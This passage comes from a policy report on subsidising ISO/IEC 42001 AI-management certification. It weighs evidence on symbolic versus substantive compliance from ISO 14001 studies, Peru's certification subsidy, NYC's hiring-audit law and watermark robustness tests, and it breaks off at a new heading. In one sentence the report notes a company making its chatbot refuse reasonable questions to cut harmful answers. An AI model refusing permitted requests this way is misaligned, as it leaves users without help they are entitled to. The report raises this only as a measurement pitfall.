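TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, replying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn the seal, that every certified site had to make changes first, and that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. The last objection has some force, because TRUSTe's rules covered the disclosure and use of personal data, and a site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking them. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, a role disclosed in the study. But TRUSTe's enforcement looks weak. Edelman counted 3,416 complaints since January 2003,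 none of which had led TRUSTe to require a change from a member. The US consumer protection regulator, the FTC (2015), later alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it promised between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

Nobody subsidised these seals, so the study shows what can happen when checks are lax rather than when prices fall. An accredited ISO/IEC 42001 audit is also much more demanding than TRUSTe's review was. The comparison is most relevant to a scheme that pays for any AI-related certificate, as Bucheon's nearly does, because a firm can then choose the certificate with the easiest check.

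### When fees keep careful firms out

The opposing argument is that a high fee can select for large firms rather than careful ones, because certification is a heavier burden on small firms. A careful firm with eight staff may be unable to recover the cost even when a careless firm with 200 can.

*Quality Signaling through Certification in Developing Countries* (Auriol and Schilizzi, 2015) models this problem for goods whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them, such as medicines and some seeds. Credible certification has a fixed cost, *K*. If the uncertified product is worthless and the certified one could bring buyers and sellers a total benefit of *S*, society gains from certification when *S* exceeds *K*. But in this model a single seller captures only half of *S* as profit, so it certifies only if *S* is at least 2*K*. An independent certifier funded by fees faces the same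 threshold.

If *K* is £1 million and *S* is £1.5 million, for example, nobody certifies, although society would be £500,000 better off if someone did. The government can pay the £1 million, but raising it through taxes does some economic damage. Auriol and Schilizzi cite an estimate of about 30 pence of damage per pound raised in rich countries, which brings the total cost to £1.3 million and leaves a gain of £200,000. For developing countries they cite a World Bank benchmark of 90 pence, which brings the cost to £1.9 million, so the subsidy does more harm than good.

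Even in this model, the case for public money is limited. With damage of 30 pence per pound, its formulas imply that public funding is the best choice only when the benefit of certification is between 1.3 and about 2.1 times the fixed cost. Below that range certification is not worth having, and above it funding certification through fees costs less. The model also assumes that certification is perfectly accurate, which rules out symbolic compliance. *K* is the cost of setting up a credible certifier, and ISO/IEC 42001 already has one, so the result applies only loosely to grants for individual firms.

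Auriol and Schilizzi compare the theory with data on certified rice seed in 45 countries around 1990. Farmers used more certified seed in richer countries, but public subsidies and price controls had no detectable positive effect. The data are poor, and governments may have intervened where farmers were slow to adopt it. They also suggest that farmers may not have wanted the seed, because a variety that fails in a dry year can ruin a family with no insurance.

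A subsidy can nevertheless make both a certificate and its absence more informative. Suppose that half of 1,000 firms are careful, and that 200 firms, 160 of them careful, certify without help. The 800 uncertified firms then include 340 careful ones, so a buyer who avoids all uncertified firms misses many good suppliers. If a subsidy leads another 250 careful small firms and 50 careless ones to certify, the careful share rises from 80 to 82 per cent among certified firms and falls from 43 to 18 per cent among uncertified firms.

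A subsidy raises the share of certified firms that are careful if the firms it brings in are more careful, on average, than those already certified. This is plausible if the fee is the main obstacle to certification and careless firms struggle to pass, but much less so if consultants sell documents that satisfy the auditor.

Other theoretical work also favours wide uptake. In a model by Creane, Jeitschko and Sim, only a few good producers may certify when certification is costly or imperfect, but their departure from the uncertified market can still make it collapse, leaving the remaining good producers with nowhere to sell. *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022) finds that a regulator who wants an informed market prefers a less precise certificate that more sellers obtain, partly because buyers then become suspicious of sellers without one. But a certificate that any firm could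 get would give buyers no information, however many firms held it.

### Additionality in Peru

A study of a Peruvian programme measured additionality directly, though for older standards. Innóvate Perú, a government agency, paid up to half the cost of certification to the quality standard ISO 9001 or a similar one, to a maximum of $14,000. Outside reviewers scored each project out of 100, and the agency funded those that scored at least 70. *Process Standards and Management Practices* (Alfaro-Serrano, 2019) compares firms just above the cutoff with firms just below it. These firms are much alike, so a sudden difference at the cutoff in how many certify is probably due to the subsidy.

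About 17 per cent of unfunded applicants certified anyway. Scoring above the cutoff raised the probability of certifying by about 65 percentage points. Some firms above the cutoff did not take the money, so the effect of receiving the subsidy was larger, closer to 80 points. The average grant was $11,000, so each additional certificate cost roughly $14,000. This is a better result than in the worked example, where 40 per cent would have certified anyway. It may slightly overstate the programme's effect, since rejected firms could submit a new project later and some may have put off certifying to do so.

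Micro-firms made up 95 per cent of firms in Peru but only a third of applicants, and manufacturing and related industries were heavily overrepresented. So although the scheme was meant for smaller businesses, it mostly reached the larger and more organised among them.

Some of the newcomers did more than paperwork. In a survey three years later, funded firms scored about 0.13 higher, or a third of the average score, on a management index that runs from 0 to 1. They tracked their performance and set targets more often, but did not change how they rewarded staff. The scores come from managers' own answers, and an average cannot show whether many firms changed a little or a few changed a lot. The index also measures general management, which is different from testing an AI system for harm.

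### Conditions that raise additionality

Innóvate Perú limited its subsidy to firms with annual sales below $2.8 million, made them pay at least half of the cost, and used site visits and proof of payment to check that projects went ahead. Alfaro-Serrano did not test these conditions separately, so we can only reason about which of them kept additionality high.

The most obvious condition is to exclude firms that already hold the certificate from any certification body, or that signed an audit contract before applying. An agency could also turn away firms whose customers already require the certificate, although firms have good reason not to disclose such contracts. A sales ceiling is cruder but easier to check. Deadlines should be long enough for a firm starting from nothing, unlike Bucheon's, which favours firms that are nearly ready. Peru gave a quarter of the marks for a project's viability,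 which carries a similar risk because the most viable project may be one that would have gone ahead without the subsidy.

In the earlier example, suppose such rules exclude 200 of the 400 firms that would have certified anyway and deter 60 of the 600 newcomers. The ministry then spends £6.66 million on 540 additional certificates, or about £12,300 each instead of £15,000. The excluded firms still certify at their own expense, so the share of certified firms that are careful rises only from 50 to 51 per cent.

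To raise that share, the agency would have to favour careful firms, for instance by asking applicants for test records from before they applied. This would make the certificate more useful to buyers. But firms with good test records have the least to improve, so the subsidy would improve practice at fewer firms.

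## What certified firms change in practice

In the worked examples so far, the share of newly certified firms that change their practice was an assumption. The best evidence on the real share comes from ISO 14001, an environmental management standard introduced in 1996. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it is a management system standard that sets no required level of performance. It is easier to study because factories measure their energy use and in some countries must report their pollution.

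### How paperwork and practice come apart

Organisation theorists call the gap between a firm's paperwork and its daily practice "decoupling". Olivier Boiral found it in his 2007 case studies of ISO 14001. *Does Symbolism Benefit Environmental and Business Performance* (Ferrón-Vílchez, 2016) describes one of the patterns Boiral identified, "ritual integration", as strong outside pressure combined with little employee involvement.

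Iatridis and Kesidou (2018), in *What Drives Substantive Versus Symbolic Implementation of ISO 14001*, interviewed managers at 45 certified small and medium-sized manufacturers in the Athens region of Greece. The questions followed the standard's four steps: plan, do, check and act. The interviewers also asked for records, such as corrective actions and minutes of management reviews, and counted a firm's implementation as substantive only if it could produce them. Only 16 firms qualified. The other 29, nearly two thirds, had implemented the standard symbolically.

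| Step | What the symbolic firms had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | A policy, a list of environmental impacts, a record of relevant laws, and objectives | Close attention to changes in the law, or data on progress towards the objectives |
| Do | A documented management system | Daily use of the system, which managers regarded as red tape |
| Check | An external audit each year | Frequent monitoring and measurement |
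| Act | In some firms, a person responsible for finding failures | Corrections made as problems arose; firms updated the paperwork just before the audit |

The symbolic firms did best at planning, the step that mostly involves writing documents. All 29 had a policy and objectives, so an auditor who read only those documents would have had little reason to fail any of them.

In most of the small firms, one person without an official title looked after the standard, while a medium-sized firm typically had a department of three. Iatridis and Kesidou did not test whether this difference in staffing affected implementation, but 11 of the 19 medium-sized firms implemented the standard substantively, compared with 5 of the 26 small ones. This result is discouraging for subsidy schemes, which mostly aim at small firms.

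A firm's reason for certifying seems to have mattered as well. Most managers said they needed the certificate to bid for public contracts, and 28 described pressure from business customers or competitors. Eight of the 16 substantive firms instead wanted to sell abroad, where buyers distrusted Greek companies and kept assessing their performance. The other eight wanted to cut costs and raise productivity, a reason only ten firms in total gave. A public buyer who asks for a certificate but never checks how suppliers operate gives them no reason to do more than obtain one. South Korea's purchasing priority for verified AI could have the same weakness.

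The two-thirds figure is rough. Senior auditors from the certification bodies had encouraged firms to take part, which may have led managers to exaggerate their diligence. The test was also strict, because a firm that took three steps seriously and neglected the fourth counted as symbolic. But a firm with a well-kept file could have passed without deserving to. The study did not measure the firms' pollution, and it took place in Greece during a deep recession, when managers said that the government lacked the resources to monitor implementation.

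Even a diligent firm's certificate may not reflect its practice as a whole if the certificate's scope is narrow. Companies usually certify ISO 14001 site by site, and may start with the easiest sites. Among the 512 multinationals in *Greener standards, cleaner production?* (2025), the average company had certified 51 per cent of its sites. An AI company could likewise certify its products one at a time, starting with the easiest.

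### Firms that have a system but no certificate

Some firms follow the practices in a standard without certifying. King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, studied 7,899 American factories from 1995 to 2001 to separate the effect of having an environmental management system from that of certifying it. Factories whose toxic waste exceeds a threshold must report it to the US government every year. They also report production changes that reduce waste, and where the ideas came from. The researchers treated a factory as having a working system if the ideas came from sources such as internal audits or a formal employee suggestion scheme. They measured performance by comparing a factory's waste, weighted by toxicity, with the amount expected for its size and industry.

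Certified factories were more likely than others to have a system, so the certificate gave buyers some evidence that a factory had one. Over the following year, factories with a system improved by 0.08 standard deviations more than those without one. This small gain would move a typical factory from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile of its industry. Certification came with a further improvement of 0.06 standard deviations, which King and colleagues did not count as statistically significant.

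This is weak evidence that certification adds nothing. The estimate for certification is three quarters as large as the one for having a system, and about twice its standard error. That is borderline by the usual 5 per cent test, but the study used a 1 per cent threshold because its sample was so large. King and colleagues warn against treating the result as proof of no effect, since few factories had been certified for long.

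The pressures that led factories to adopt a system differed from those that led them to certify it. Factories under stricter state regulation were more likely to have a system, but among those that had one, regulation made no detectable difference to certification. Some carmakers had announced a preference for certified sites, and factories that supplied carmakers were much more likely to certify but no more likely to have a system. One explanation is that regulators can check whether a system works, while a distant customer has to rely on the certificate.

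Certified factories also performed worse than their peers, by 0.18 standard deviations, which would put a typical one at about the 43rd percentile. Certification probably didn't make them dirtier, since factories with poor records were more likely to adopt a system and then to certify it, perhaps because they had more to prove to customers. King and colleagues point out the paradox that if the practices in a standard help weak performers most, they will want the certificate, and it can no longer identify the best firms.

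Many factories had adopted good practices before ISO 14001 existed and certified later to get credit for them. King and colleagues call this "reverse decoupling". An AI company that already tests its models carefully may do the same. Subsidising its certificate would give customers accurate information about the company, but would improve safety only if customers acted on that information.

Ferrón-Vílchez made a similar comparison using a 2003 OECD survey of 1,214 manufacturers in seven countries. Managers reported whether their firm was certified to ISO 14001 and which of five environmental impacts it regularly monitored: use of natural resources, solid waste, wastewater, local air pollution and global pollutants such as greenhouse gases. Ferrón-Vílchez classed firms that monitored at least three as wide monitors.

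| | Narrow monitoring | Wide monitoring | Share with wide monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 100 | 177 | 64% |
| Not certified | 443 | 495 | 53% |

Certification was a poor indicator of how many impacts a firm monitored. More than a third of certified firms monitored two impacts or fewer, while more than half of uncertified firms monitored at least three.

Managers also reported whether each impact had fallen, per unit of output, over the previous three years. Among firms with narrow monitoring, certified firms were not significantly more likely to report a reduction than uncertified ones. Firms with wide monitoring were more likely to report reductions on all five measures, with or without a certificate. If a firm with narrow monitoring and no certificate has a 30 per cent chance of reporting lower use of natural resources, the study's estimates imply a chance of about 60 per cent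 for a similar firm with wide monitoring, and 78 per cent for one that also holds the certificate. For local air pollution, however, the estimate was slightly higher for firms with wide monitoring and no certificate than for those with both.

These results probably overstate the benefit of monitoring. The same manager answered the questions about monitoring and about reductions, which covered the same five impacts. A firm that does not measure its greenhouse gases can hardly report that they have fallen, so some of the association would appear even if monitoring had no effect on pollution. The symbolic group also had only 100 firms, too few to rule out a real improvement. The published averages are hard to reconcile with the main results, because on the scale as labelled, firms with neither a certificate nor wide monitoring made the largest reductions. This may be a labelling error, since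 the averages for the five separate impacts do not match the combined average either.

Managers who knew of government programmes to encourage environmental management were more likely to work at certified firms with wide monitoring, but no more likely to work at certified firms with narrow monitoring. This suggests that government encouragement does not necessarily produce symbolic certificates. But diligent managers are also more likely to know what the government offers, and the survey question did not cover whether the firm had taken part.

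### Energy use in large companies

The most favourable recent evidence concerns very large firms. *Greener standards, cleaner production?* followed 512 multinationals outside the service sector from 2013 to 2022. It measured certification by the share of a company's sites that held ISO 14001. An increase of one percentage point in that share was associated with 0.179 per cent less energy per unit of output in the same year. Moving from half of a company's sites to all of them would therefore correspond to about 9 per cent less energy for the same output, and to a rise of nearly 3 percentage points in the renewable share of its energy. The study found no significant link between certification and the carbon intensity of the fossil fuels that companies continued to burn.

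The study also gives a long-run effect, which is best ignored because it implies that a company with no certified sites that certified all of them would eventually cut its energy use per unit of output by more than 99 per cent. The model estimates that 96.6 per cent of one year's level of energy use carries over into the next. The long-run effect is the short-run effect divided by the remaining 3.4 per cent, which makes it about 29 times larger.

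Even the short-run result depends on the statistical method. The preferred model controls for the previous year's energy use and uses companies' past figures to correct for the possibility that energy performance affects certification. In simpler models of the same data, which leave out the previous year's energy use, the link is not significant. The study argues that these simpler models are biased, which is plausible. But the preferred model also rests on assumptions, and the study describes its findings as associations rather than proof of cause.

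It also suggests that these companies did not certify merely for show, but an average cannot establish that. If a third of certified companies cut their energy use by 27 per cent and the rest did nothing, the average reduction would still be 9 per cent. The sample also consists of listed companies averaging more than 14,000 employees, and the Greek results suggest that small firms are more likely to adopt the standard symbolically.

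### Why the studies disagree

*Greener standards, cleaner production?* summarises 16 earlier studies that measured pollution or energy use directly. Eight found that certification was associated with better results, six found no significant relationship, and two had mixed results. Counting studies is crude, but it helps show where the disagreements come from.

Sample size explains some of the null results. Four of the six studies without a significant result only compared the averages of certified and uncertified firms, in samples of 72 to 126. One of these, Aravind and Christmann (2011), compared toxic emissions at 72 American facilities. Even with equal numbers in each group, a sample of that size would reliably detect only differences of at least about two thirds of a standard deviation, several times larger than the effects King and colleagues estimated.

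Decoupling makes a real effect harder to find. If only one certified firm in three changes its practice and cuts its emissions by 15 per cent, the average cut across certified firms is 5 per cent. For this reason, Aravind and Christmann compared certified facilities with one another, and found that those that implemented the standard well had better environmental performance than those that implemented it poorly. This suggests that the certificate alone was not a reliable sign of lower emissions.

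Differences between the firms that choose to certify and those that don't can bias the results in either direction. If dirty factories certify to reassure customers, as King and colleagues found, comparing pollution levels makes the standard look less effective than it is. The standard looks more effective than it is if firms with ambitious managers are more likely to certify. Following the same firms over time removes the effect of differences that stay constant, but not the effect of changes such as the arrival of a new manager who both seeks the certificate and replaces old boilers.

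Whether certification appears to work also depends on which outcomes a study measures. Jeong and Lee (2022) studied 2,690 South Korean plants and found that certification reduced pollution but worsened energy efficiency, because certified plants installed more pollution-control equipment, which uses energy. Measuring either outcome alone would have been misleading. Barla (2007) studied 37 pulp and paper plants in Quebec and found that certification was associated with a fall in one water pollutant but no significant change in another. Similarly, a company might reduce harmful answers by making its chatbot refuse more questions, including reasonable ones. A study that counted only harmful answers would miss the reasonable questions refused.

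The studies suggest that ISO 14001 leads to modest improvements in some firms and little or none in many others. In the study of Greek firms, 36 per cent implemented the standard substantively, which is close to the 30 per cent used in the earlier example. But the 36 per cent includes firms that would have certified without a subsidy, and the study did not cover what firms had done before, so the figure does not show how many firms a subsidy would change.

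### Whether symbolic firms improve later

Defenders of certification can reply that a symbolic start is better than none. A firm that gets certified to win a contract still has to appoint someone, keep records and undergo an annual audit. Staff may come to find the records useful, and a manager who began by filling in forms may gain enough influence to change how the firm works. On this view, the benefits of certification take time to appear, so a study carried out soon afterwards will underestimate them.

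Some evidence fits this argument. Russo (2009) studied 242 American electronics plants and found that the longer a plant had operated under ISO 14001, the lower its emissions were. One of the diligent Greek managers said that adoption was a continuing process and that large changes could not happen overnight. In Peru, firms that had received a certification subsidy still scored higher on management practices three years later.

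But the firms with the oldest certificates are also the earliest adopters, and Ferrón-Vílchez notes that early adopters of ISO 14001 mainly wanted greater efficiency, while later ones may have cared more about appearances. Firms that gain nothing from a certificate may also let it lapse, which leaves the more committed ones in the long-certified group. Either could produce Russo's result without any firm improving. By contrast, Testa and colleagues (2014) found that at 229 heavily polluting Italian plants, ISO 14001 had a stronger effect on emissions in the short run, while EMAS, the European Union's own environmental scheme, had a stronger effect in the long run. Effort could well fade after certification, because keeping a certificate takes less work than getting the first one.

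None of these studies identified symbolically compliant firms at the start and then checked on them later, as a proper test would require. The Greek researchers interviewed each firm only once, and *Greener standards, cleaner production?* had no data on how old the certificates were.

The stepping-stone effect would have to be fairly strong to change the economics of a subsidy. In the earlier example, a ministry spent £9 million on 600 additional certificates, and 180 of those firms changed their practice, which works out at £50,000 for each firm that changed. Suppose that 5 per cent of the remaining 420 start to take the standard seriously each year. After three years there are about 60 more diligent firms, and the cost per diligent firm falls to £37,500. But if 10 per cent of the original 180 also slip back each year, only about 131 of them are still diligent by then, and the cost is about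 £47,000. Nobody has measured either rate for AI certificates.

### What is known about AI

There seems to be no published study of what firms changed when they adopted ISO/IEC 42001. This is partly because even the earliest holders have not yet completed a three-year certification cycle. The data are also poor. King and colleagues could compare thousands of factories because American law made them report their toxic waste in the same way. AI companies have no equivalent duty to report how often their systems make harmful errors, so a researcher would have to rely on managers' answers or test the systems directly.

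The nearest evidence comes from New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, which covers employers that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. Before using such a tool, an employer must have had an independent auditor check it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and of each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 30 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7.

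The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 has met its duty under this law, although it may still face a claim under ordinary discrimination law. The audit categories do not include age, so the software that Alder and Birch sell could rank older applicants unfairly without the audit showing it.

Few employers have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may still have complied, since the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Some employers use no such tools, and others have a good deal of room to decide that theirs do not count. They also have a reason to read the law narrowly, since publishing a poor ratio could help a rejected applicant to sue. An outsider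 cannot tell an employer with nothing to report from one that is ignoring the law, which is why the researchers speak of "null compliance".

Enforcement has been weak. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the responsible city department had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. When the state's auditors examined the same companies, they found at least 17 potential cases.

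Local Law 144 is an imperfect comparison for a subsidised certificate because its audit is mandatory, and many employers would presumably prefer to avoid it. A firm that seeks ISO/IEC 42001 certification wants the certificate, and an accredited auditor returns every year. However, the law requires a specified measurement of how a system treats people, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not. The evidence so far shows whether employers publish that measurement, but not whether any of them changed or abandoned a tool because of the result.

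Rules on watermarks, hidden signals that identify content as AI-generated, have a similar gap. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark such content in a machine-readable way that is as robust as technically feasible. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) argues that without a numerical threshold for robustness, a company can use a weak watermark and still claim to comply.

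A small test covered four watermarking methods from Google and Meta, with five samples for each. For text and audio, the detectors found the watermark in 9 of 10 original samples but in only 1 of 20 after ordinary changes, such as paraphrasing the text or altering the speed of the audio. For images and video, they found it in all 10 originals and 19 of 20 altered samples. The text and audio watermarks may be fragile because the problem is hard, not because anyone wanted a token measure. The test also used openly available models in place of some commercial products. Still, a company could describe all four methods as watermarking, and only testing altered samples showed which ones still worked after ordinary changes.

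## Subsidies and environmental certification in Japan and China

Few of the ISO 14001 studies described so far looked at firms with public support, but two others did, one in Japan and one in China. In both countries, support led more firms to adopt environmental management systems. Certified factories in Japan also reported using fewer resources and producing less waste, whereas subsidies in China had no detectable effect on how firms operated.

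### Local assistance in Japan

*Is a voluntary approach an effective environmental policy instrument* (Arimura, Hibiki and Katayama, 2008) analysed the Japanese part of the OECD survey that Ferrón-Vílchez later used. In 2003 researchers sent questionnaires to 4,757 manufacturing firms with at least 50 employees, and 1,499 replied. *Environmental Policies and Firm-Level Management Practices in Japan*, by Hibiki and Arimura, reports that 34 per cent of the factories that replied had ISO 14001, but estimates a national share of only 15 per cent for factories of that size. Environmentally keen factories were therefore probably more likely to reply.

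Only 242 facilities, or 18 per cent, said the authorities had a programme to encourage environmental management systems. Municipalities ran most of these programmes, and a facility could report several kinds of help.

| Kind of help | Facilities reporting it | Share of the 242 |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the value of such systems | 169 | 70% |
| Financial support | 92 | 38% |
| Preference in public purchasing | 77 | 32% |
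| Special recognition or an award | 68 | 28% |
| Technical assistance | 67 | 28% |
| Faster environmental permits | 46 | 19% |
| Less stringent regulatory thresholds | 43 | 18% |
| Fewer inspections | 19 | 8% |

According to *ISO と環境管理* (Arimura, 2017), the information came through websites and free briefings, and the financial support went towards certification costs. Some regions also set up simpler certificates. Facilities in the survey had spent an average of 19.4 million yen (about $165,000 at the time) on ISO 14001 certification, including staff time. The three that held KES, a certificate from Kyoto, had spent an average of 0.4 million yen. A scheme like KES lowers the firm's cost *c* without a subsidy, but it may also lower the private gain *b*, since a foreign buyer has probably never heard of the certificate.

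Of the facilities with a programme, 60 per cent had a management system, compared with 31 per cent of the others. Some of that gap could be because places with programmes had larger factories or more exporters. *Is ISO 14001 a gateway to more advanced voluntary action* (Arimura, Darnall and Katayama, 2011) adjusts for such differences and estimates that a programme raised the probability of certification by about 21 percentage points. Arimura gives a lower figure, 13.5 per cent, from research with Katayama's group in Sydney. The 21-point estimate treats all programmes alike, so it cannot show whether the money or the advice had more effect.

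Among facilities that had considered a management system, 74 per cent rated regulators' incentives as an unimportant reason for doing so. Most facilities had no such incentives available, so this is weaker evidence against incentives than it appears.

### What the certified factories reported

Among facilities with a management system, 72 per cent reported a fall in their use of natural resources, such as energy and water, per unit of output over the previous three years, compared with 25 per cent of those without a system. For solid waste, the figures were 76 and 34 per cent. Many facilities without a system answered that the question did not apply. Excluding "not applicable" answers narrows the gaps slightly, to 73 against 32 per cent for resources and 78 against 42 per cent for waste.

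Hibiki and Arimura warn that these gaps may partly reflect which factories chose to adopt a system. Arimura and colleagues (2008) therefore allowed for hidden factors, such as a manager's attitude, that might affect both certification and performance. They found that the hidden factors that made a facility more likely to certify were associated with worse environmental performance, so a simple comparison would understate the benefit of certification. This fits the American finding that factories with poor records were more likely to certify. After correcting for these factors, they still found that certification reduced resource use, solid waste and wastewater.

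Corrections of this kind usually rely on an instrument, which affects the outcome only by changing whether a facility certifies. The 2011 paper used the assistance programmes as its instrument. One objection is that keen managers are more likely to know what their municipality offers, a problem that also affected Ferrón-Vílchez's results. The researchers telephoned the municipalities of facilities they could locate, and found that managers' answers reflected real differences in the assistance offered.

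In their 2011 paper, Arimura and colleagues examined whether certification made facilities more likely to regularly assess their suppliers' environmental performance and to require suppliers to take environmental measures. The assistance programmes required neither practice, so it is plausible that they affected these practices only through certification. Certification raised the probability of assessing suppliers by an estimated 42 percentage points and of imposing requirements on them by an estimated 51.

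A simpler method gave results more relevant to subsidies, because economists usually interpret such results as the effect on facilities that certified only because of a programme. The estimates were 74 and 84 points, with margins of error of about 45 points either way. They are too imprecise to show that these facilities changed more than other firms, but they give no sign that they changed less. However, a manager could truthfully answer yes after sending each supplier a form, and the survey did not establish whether any supplier polluted less.

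The same instrument is harder to defend for waste or electricity, because a council adviser may help a factory cut its waste whether or not it certifies. Some of the same researchers later became more cautious. In *The effect of ISO 14001 on environmental performance*, Arimura, Darnall and colleagues (2016) concluded that standard instruments may not be enough to deal with self-selection, and that the effect of certification varies by country and type of impact.

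The outcomes are also reported by the managers themselves. Such reports can cover impacts that a pollution register does not, such as paper and electricity use. But they give only the direction of change, not the amount, and the managers of certified factories had a reason to believe that the effort had worked. As in Ferrón-Vílchez's study, some of the gap may also reflect who was measuring, since 96 per cent of facilities with a management system benchmarked their environmental performance, compared with 24 per cent of those without one. In addition, managers of a factory certified in 2002 were describing changes since 2000, some of which came before the certificate.

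Arimura reports one result that does not depend on the survey. Japanese law requires factories to report their releases of certain chemicals, and a comparison using these reports found that certification reduced emissions of toluene, a solvent, by about 27 per cent. Factories supply the figures themselves, but they have to give quantities.

### General environmental subsidies in China

Ren, He and colleagues (2019), in *Symbolic reactions or substantive pro‐environmental behaviour*, followed Chinese listed companies in heavily polluting industries for five years. They separated environmental management performance, which covers processes such as implementing ISO 14001, from operational performance, which covers action aimed at results, such as investment in environmental research, energy saving and emission cuts. Subsidies significantly improved management performance but had no significant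 effect on operational performance, and the researchers call this response symbolic.

Stricter enforcement of environmental law strengthened the effect of subsidies on management performance, but subsidised firms still showed no significant operational improvement.

These were general environmental subsidies, not payments for certification. A company might have received money for a water treatment plant and certified for an unrelated reason. The study is therefore evidence about what polluters do with environmental subsidies, and only indirectly about what happens when a government pays for a certificate. An effect that is not statistically significant may also be real but small, and a measure that includes investment in research is not a direct measure of emissions.

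*The impact of environmental subsidy on the performance of corporate environmental responsibility* (2022) reached a similar result with listed firms in all industries from 2010 to 2020. It used a commercial database to score firms on environmental concepts and systems, emissions disclosure, and emissions control. Because firms that do more for the environment may attract more subsidies, the study used the average subsidy in a firm's industry as an instrument. Subsidies improved the score for concepts and systems but had no significant effect on the levels of the other two. They did have a positive effect on the year-to-year changes in disclosure and control, so the conclusion depends partly on whether one looks at levels or changes. Subsidised firms also spent less on research and development.

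Other Chinese evidence is more favourable. Wang and Zhang (2020), in *Do state subsidies increase corporate environmental spending*, found that listed firms with more state subsidies spent more on the environment between 2011 and 2018, though higher spending does not guarantee lower pollution. The finding is in some tension with the result of Ren and colleagues, whose operational measure includes some kinds of environmental investment.

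### Payment timing and the pursuit of subsidies

Firms that are paid before they do the work may have little reason to do it well. *The Impact of Environmental Subsidies and Enforcement on Green Innovation* (2025) studied 1,254 listed Chinese firms in polluting industries from 2012 to 2021. It found that, overall, subsidies reduced green innovation, meaning new technology that reduces environmental harm. It attributed this mainly to subsidies paid before a project began, those with a specified purpose, and those for preventing pollution rather than treating it afterwards.

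The timing result supports paying later, but late payments may look effective even if they change nothing, because a government that pays afterwards can choose firms that have already succeeded. The study suggests that subsidies for specified purposes can push firms towards short-term compliance. A grant for obtaining one named certificate could have the same effect.

Under strict enforcement, the effect of subsidies on green innovation became positive, whereas Ren and colleagues found that enforcement made no difference to operational performance. The two studies measured different outcomes over different periods. China brought in a much stricter environmental law in 2015. The journal accepted Ren and colleagues' paper in February 2019, so their data cover at most a few years under that law, while the later study's data run to 2021. Enforcement may have needed time to work, though neither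 study tested this.

Firms could also certify in order to look deserving and obtain subsidies. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Voluntary environmental regulations, greenwashing and green innovation*, looked for signs of this among listed Chinese firms from 2008 to 2020. They found that ISO 14001 increased both the amount and the quality of green innovation, and that the increase did not appear to be a ploy to defraud the government of subsidies. The effect was weaker in firms that did more greenwashing (exaggerating their environmental record). Chasing subsidies is therefore less likely to explain the average result, but some firms may still have certified for that reason.

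### Why the two countries differ

The Japanese and Chinese studies made different comparisons, so their results conflict less than they appear to. The Japanese researchers compared certified factories with uncertified ones, and about 70 per cent of the facilities with a management system reported no assistance programme. Ren and colleagues examined the effect of the subsidies. Both results could be right if certification helps firms that want to improve and does little for those attracted by money. The Japanese figures on suppliers count against this explanation, but they concern a practice that costs much less than new equipment.

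Advice may also work better than cash. An adviser can show a factory where it wastes electricity, while a company can spend a general subsidy in many ways. This explanation is untested, because 38 per cent of the Japanese facilities with a programme reported financial support and nobody has compared them with those that received only advice.

The studies also covered different kinds of firms. About 11 per cent of the Japanese firms were listed on a stock exchange, and the average facility had 285 employees. Ren and colleagues studied only listed companies in heavily polluting industries. Size alone is unlikely to explain the results, because smaller firms in Greece were more likely to implement ISO 14001 symbolically. Political ties may matter more, since subsidies worked less well in state-owned firms in both the 2022 and the 2025 Chinese studies.

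A more convincing explanation is that the Japanese factories had easier improvements to make. Manufacturers can often save paper and electricity cheaply, and Arimura and colleagues suggest that ISO 14001 may work better where cost savings are clear. A steelworks or chemical plant may need expensive equipment to cut its emissions, and adopting a management system does not provide the money for it.

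The outcome measures probably widened the gap. The Japanese measure likely overstates change, since a manager could report a reduction after any small saving. A measure that gives weight to research and investment likely understates change because it may miss low-cost improvements.

The role of regulation is harder to assess. Arimura and colleagues found that environmental regulation did not weaken the effect of certification in Japan. Many Japanese factories also had pollution agreements with their municipalities, which often limited emissions and may have made certification less symbolic. But the Chinese results on enforcement are mixed, so it is unsafe to rely on regulation to have this effect.

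### Inferences for AI subsidies

A ministry can be fairly confident that subsidising ISO/IEC 42001 certification will lead to more certificates, since public support increased the use of management systems in Japan, China and Peru, but it has much less reason to expect safer AI systems. The research from Japan and China provides no better figure than the assumed 30 per cent for the share of newcomers that change their practice.

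The Japanese results probably overstate what subsidising AI certification would achieve. Saving electricity lowers a factory's bills, so its manager has a reason to continue after the audit. Testing hiring software for age bias saves Birch nothing unless a customer or a court notices the bias. Some AI controls also save money, such as monitoring that catches faults before customers complain, and a subsidy may do more good where these are common.

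The Chinese results may be too pessimistic, because the subsidies were not for certification and the firms faced expensive changes. They still matter for evaluation, because a ministry that counted only certificates and management procedures would have judged the subsidies a success. An AI agency could also record, before and after the subsidy, how often a firm tests its systems and how many releases it holds back because of the test results. If the agency scores applications as Innóvate Perú did, it could collect the same records from firms just below the cutoff and compare them with the subsidised firms.

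## Rewards for certified workplace safety and cybersecurity

Insurance claims can be a better test of certification than managers' own answers, because an injured worker or a hacked company has a reason to report what happened. Two schemes reward certification in fields where insurers keep records of claims. Canadian employers who pass a safety audit pay less for workers' compensation insurance, which covers injuries at work. Britain requires a cybersecurity certificate called Cyber Essentials for some government contracts, and now pays part of the fee for some small firms. The Canadian evidence suggests that certification prevented some injuries, at least in larger firms. The British evidence is much weaker than the official figures suggest.

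### How the Certificate of Recognition works

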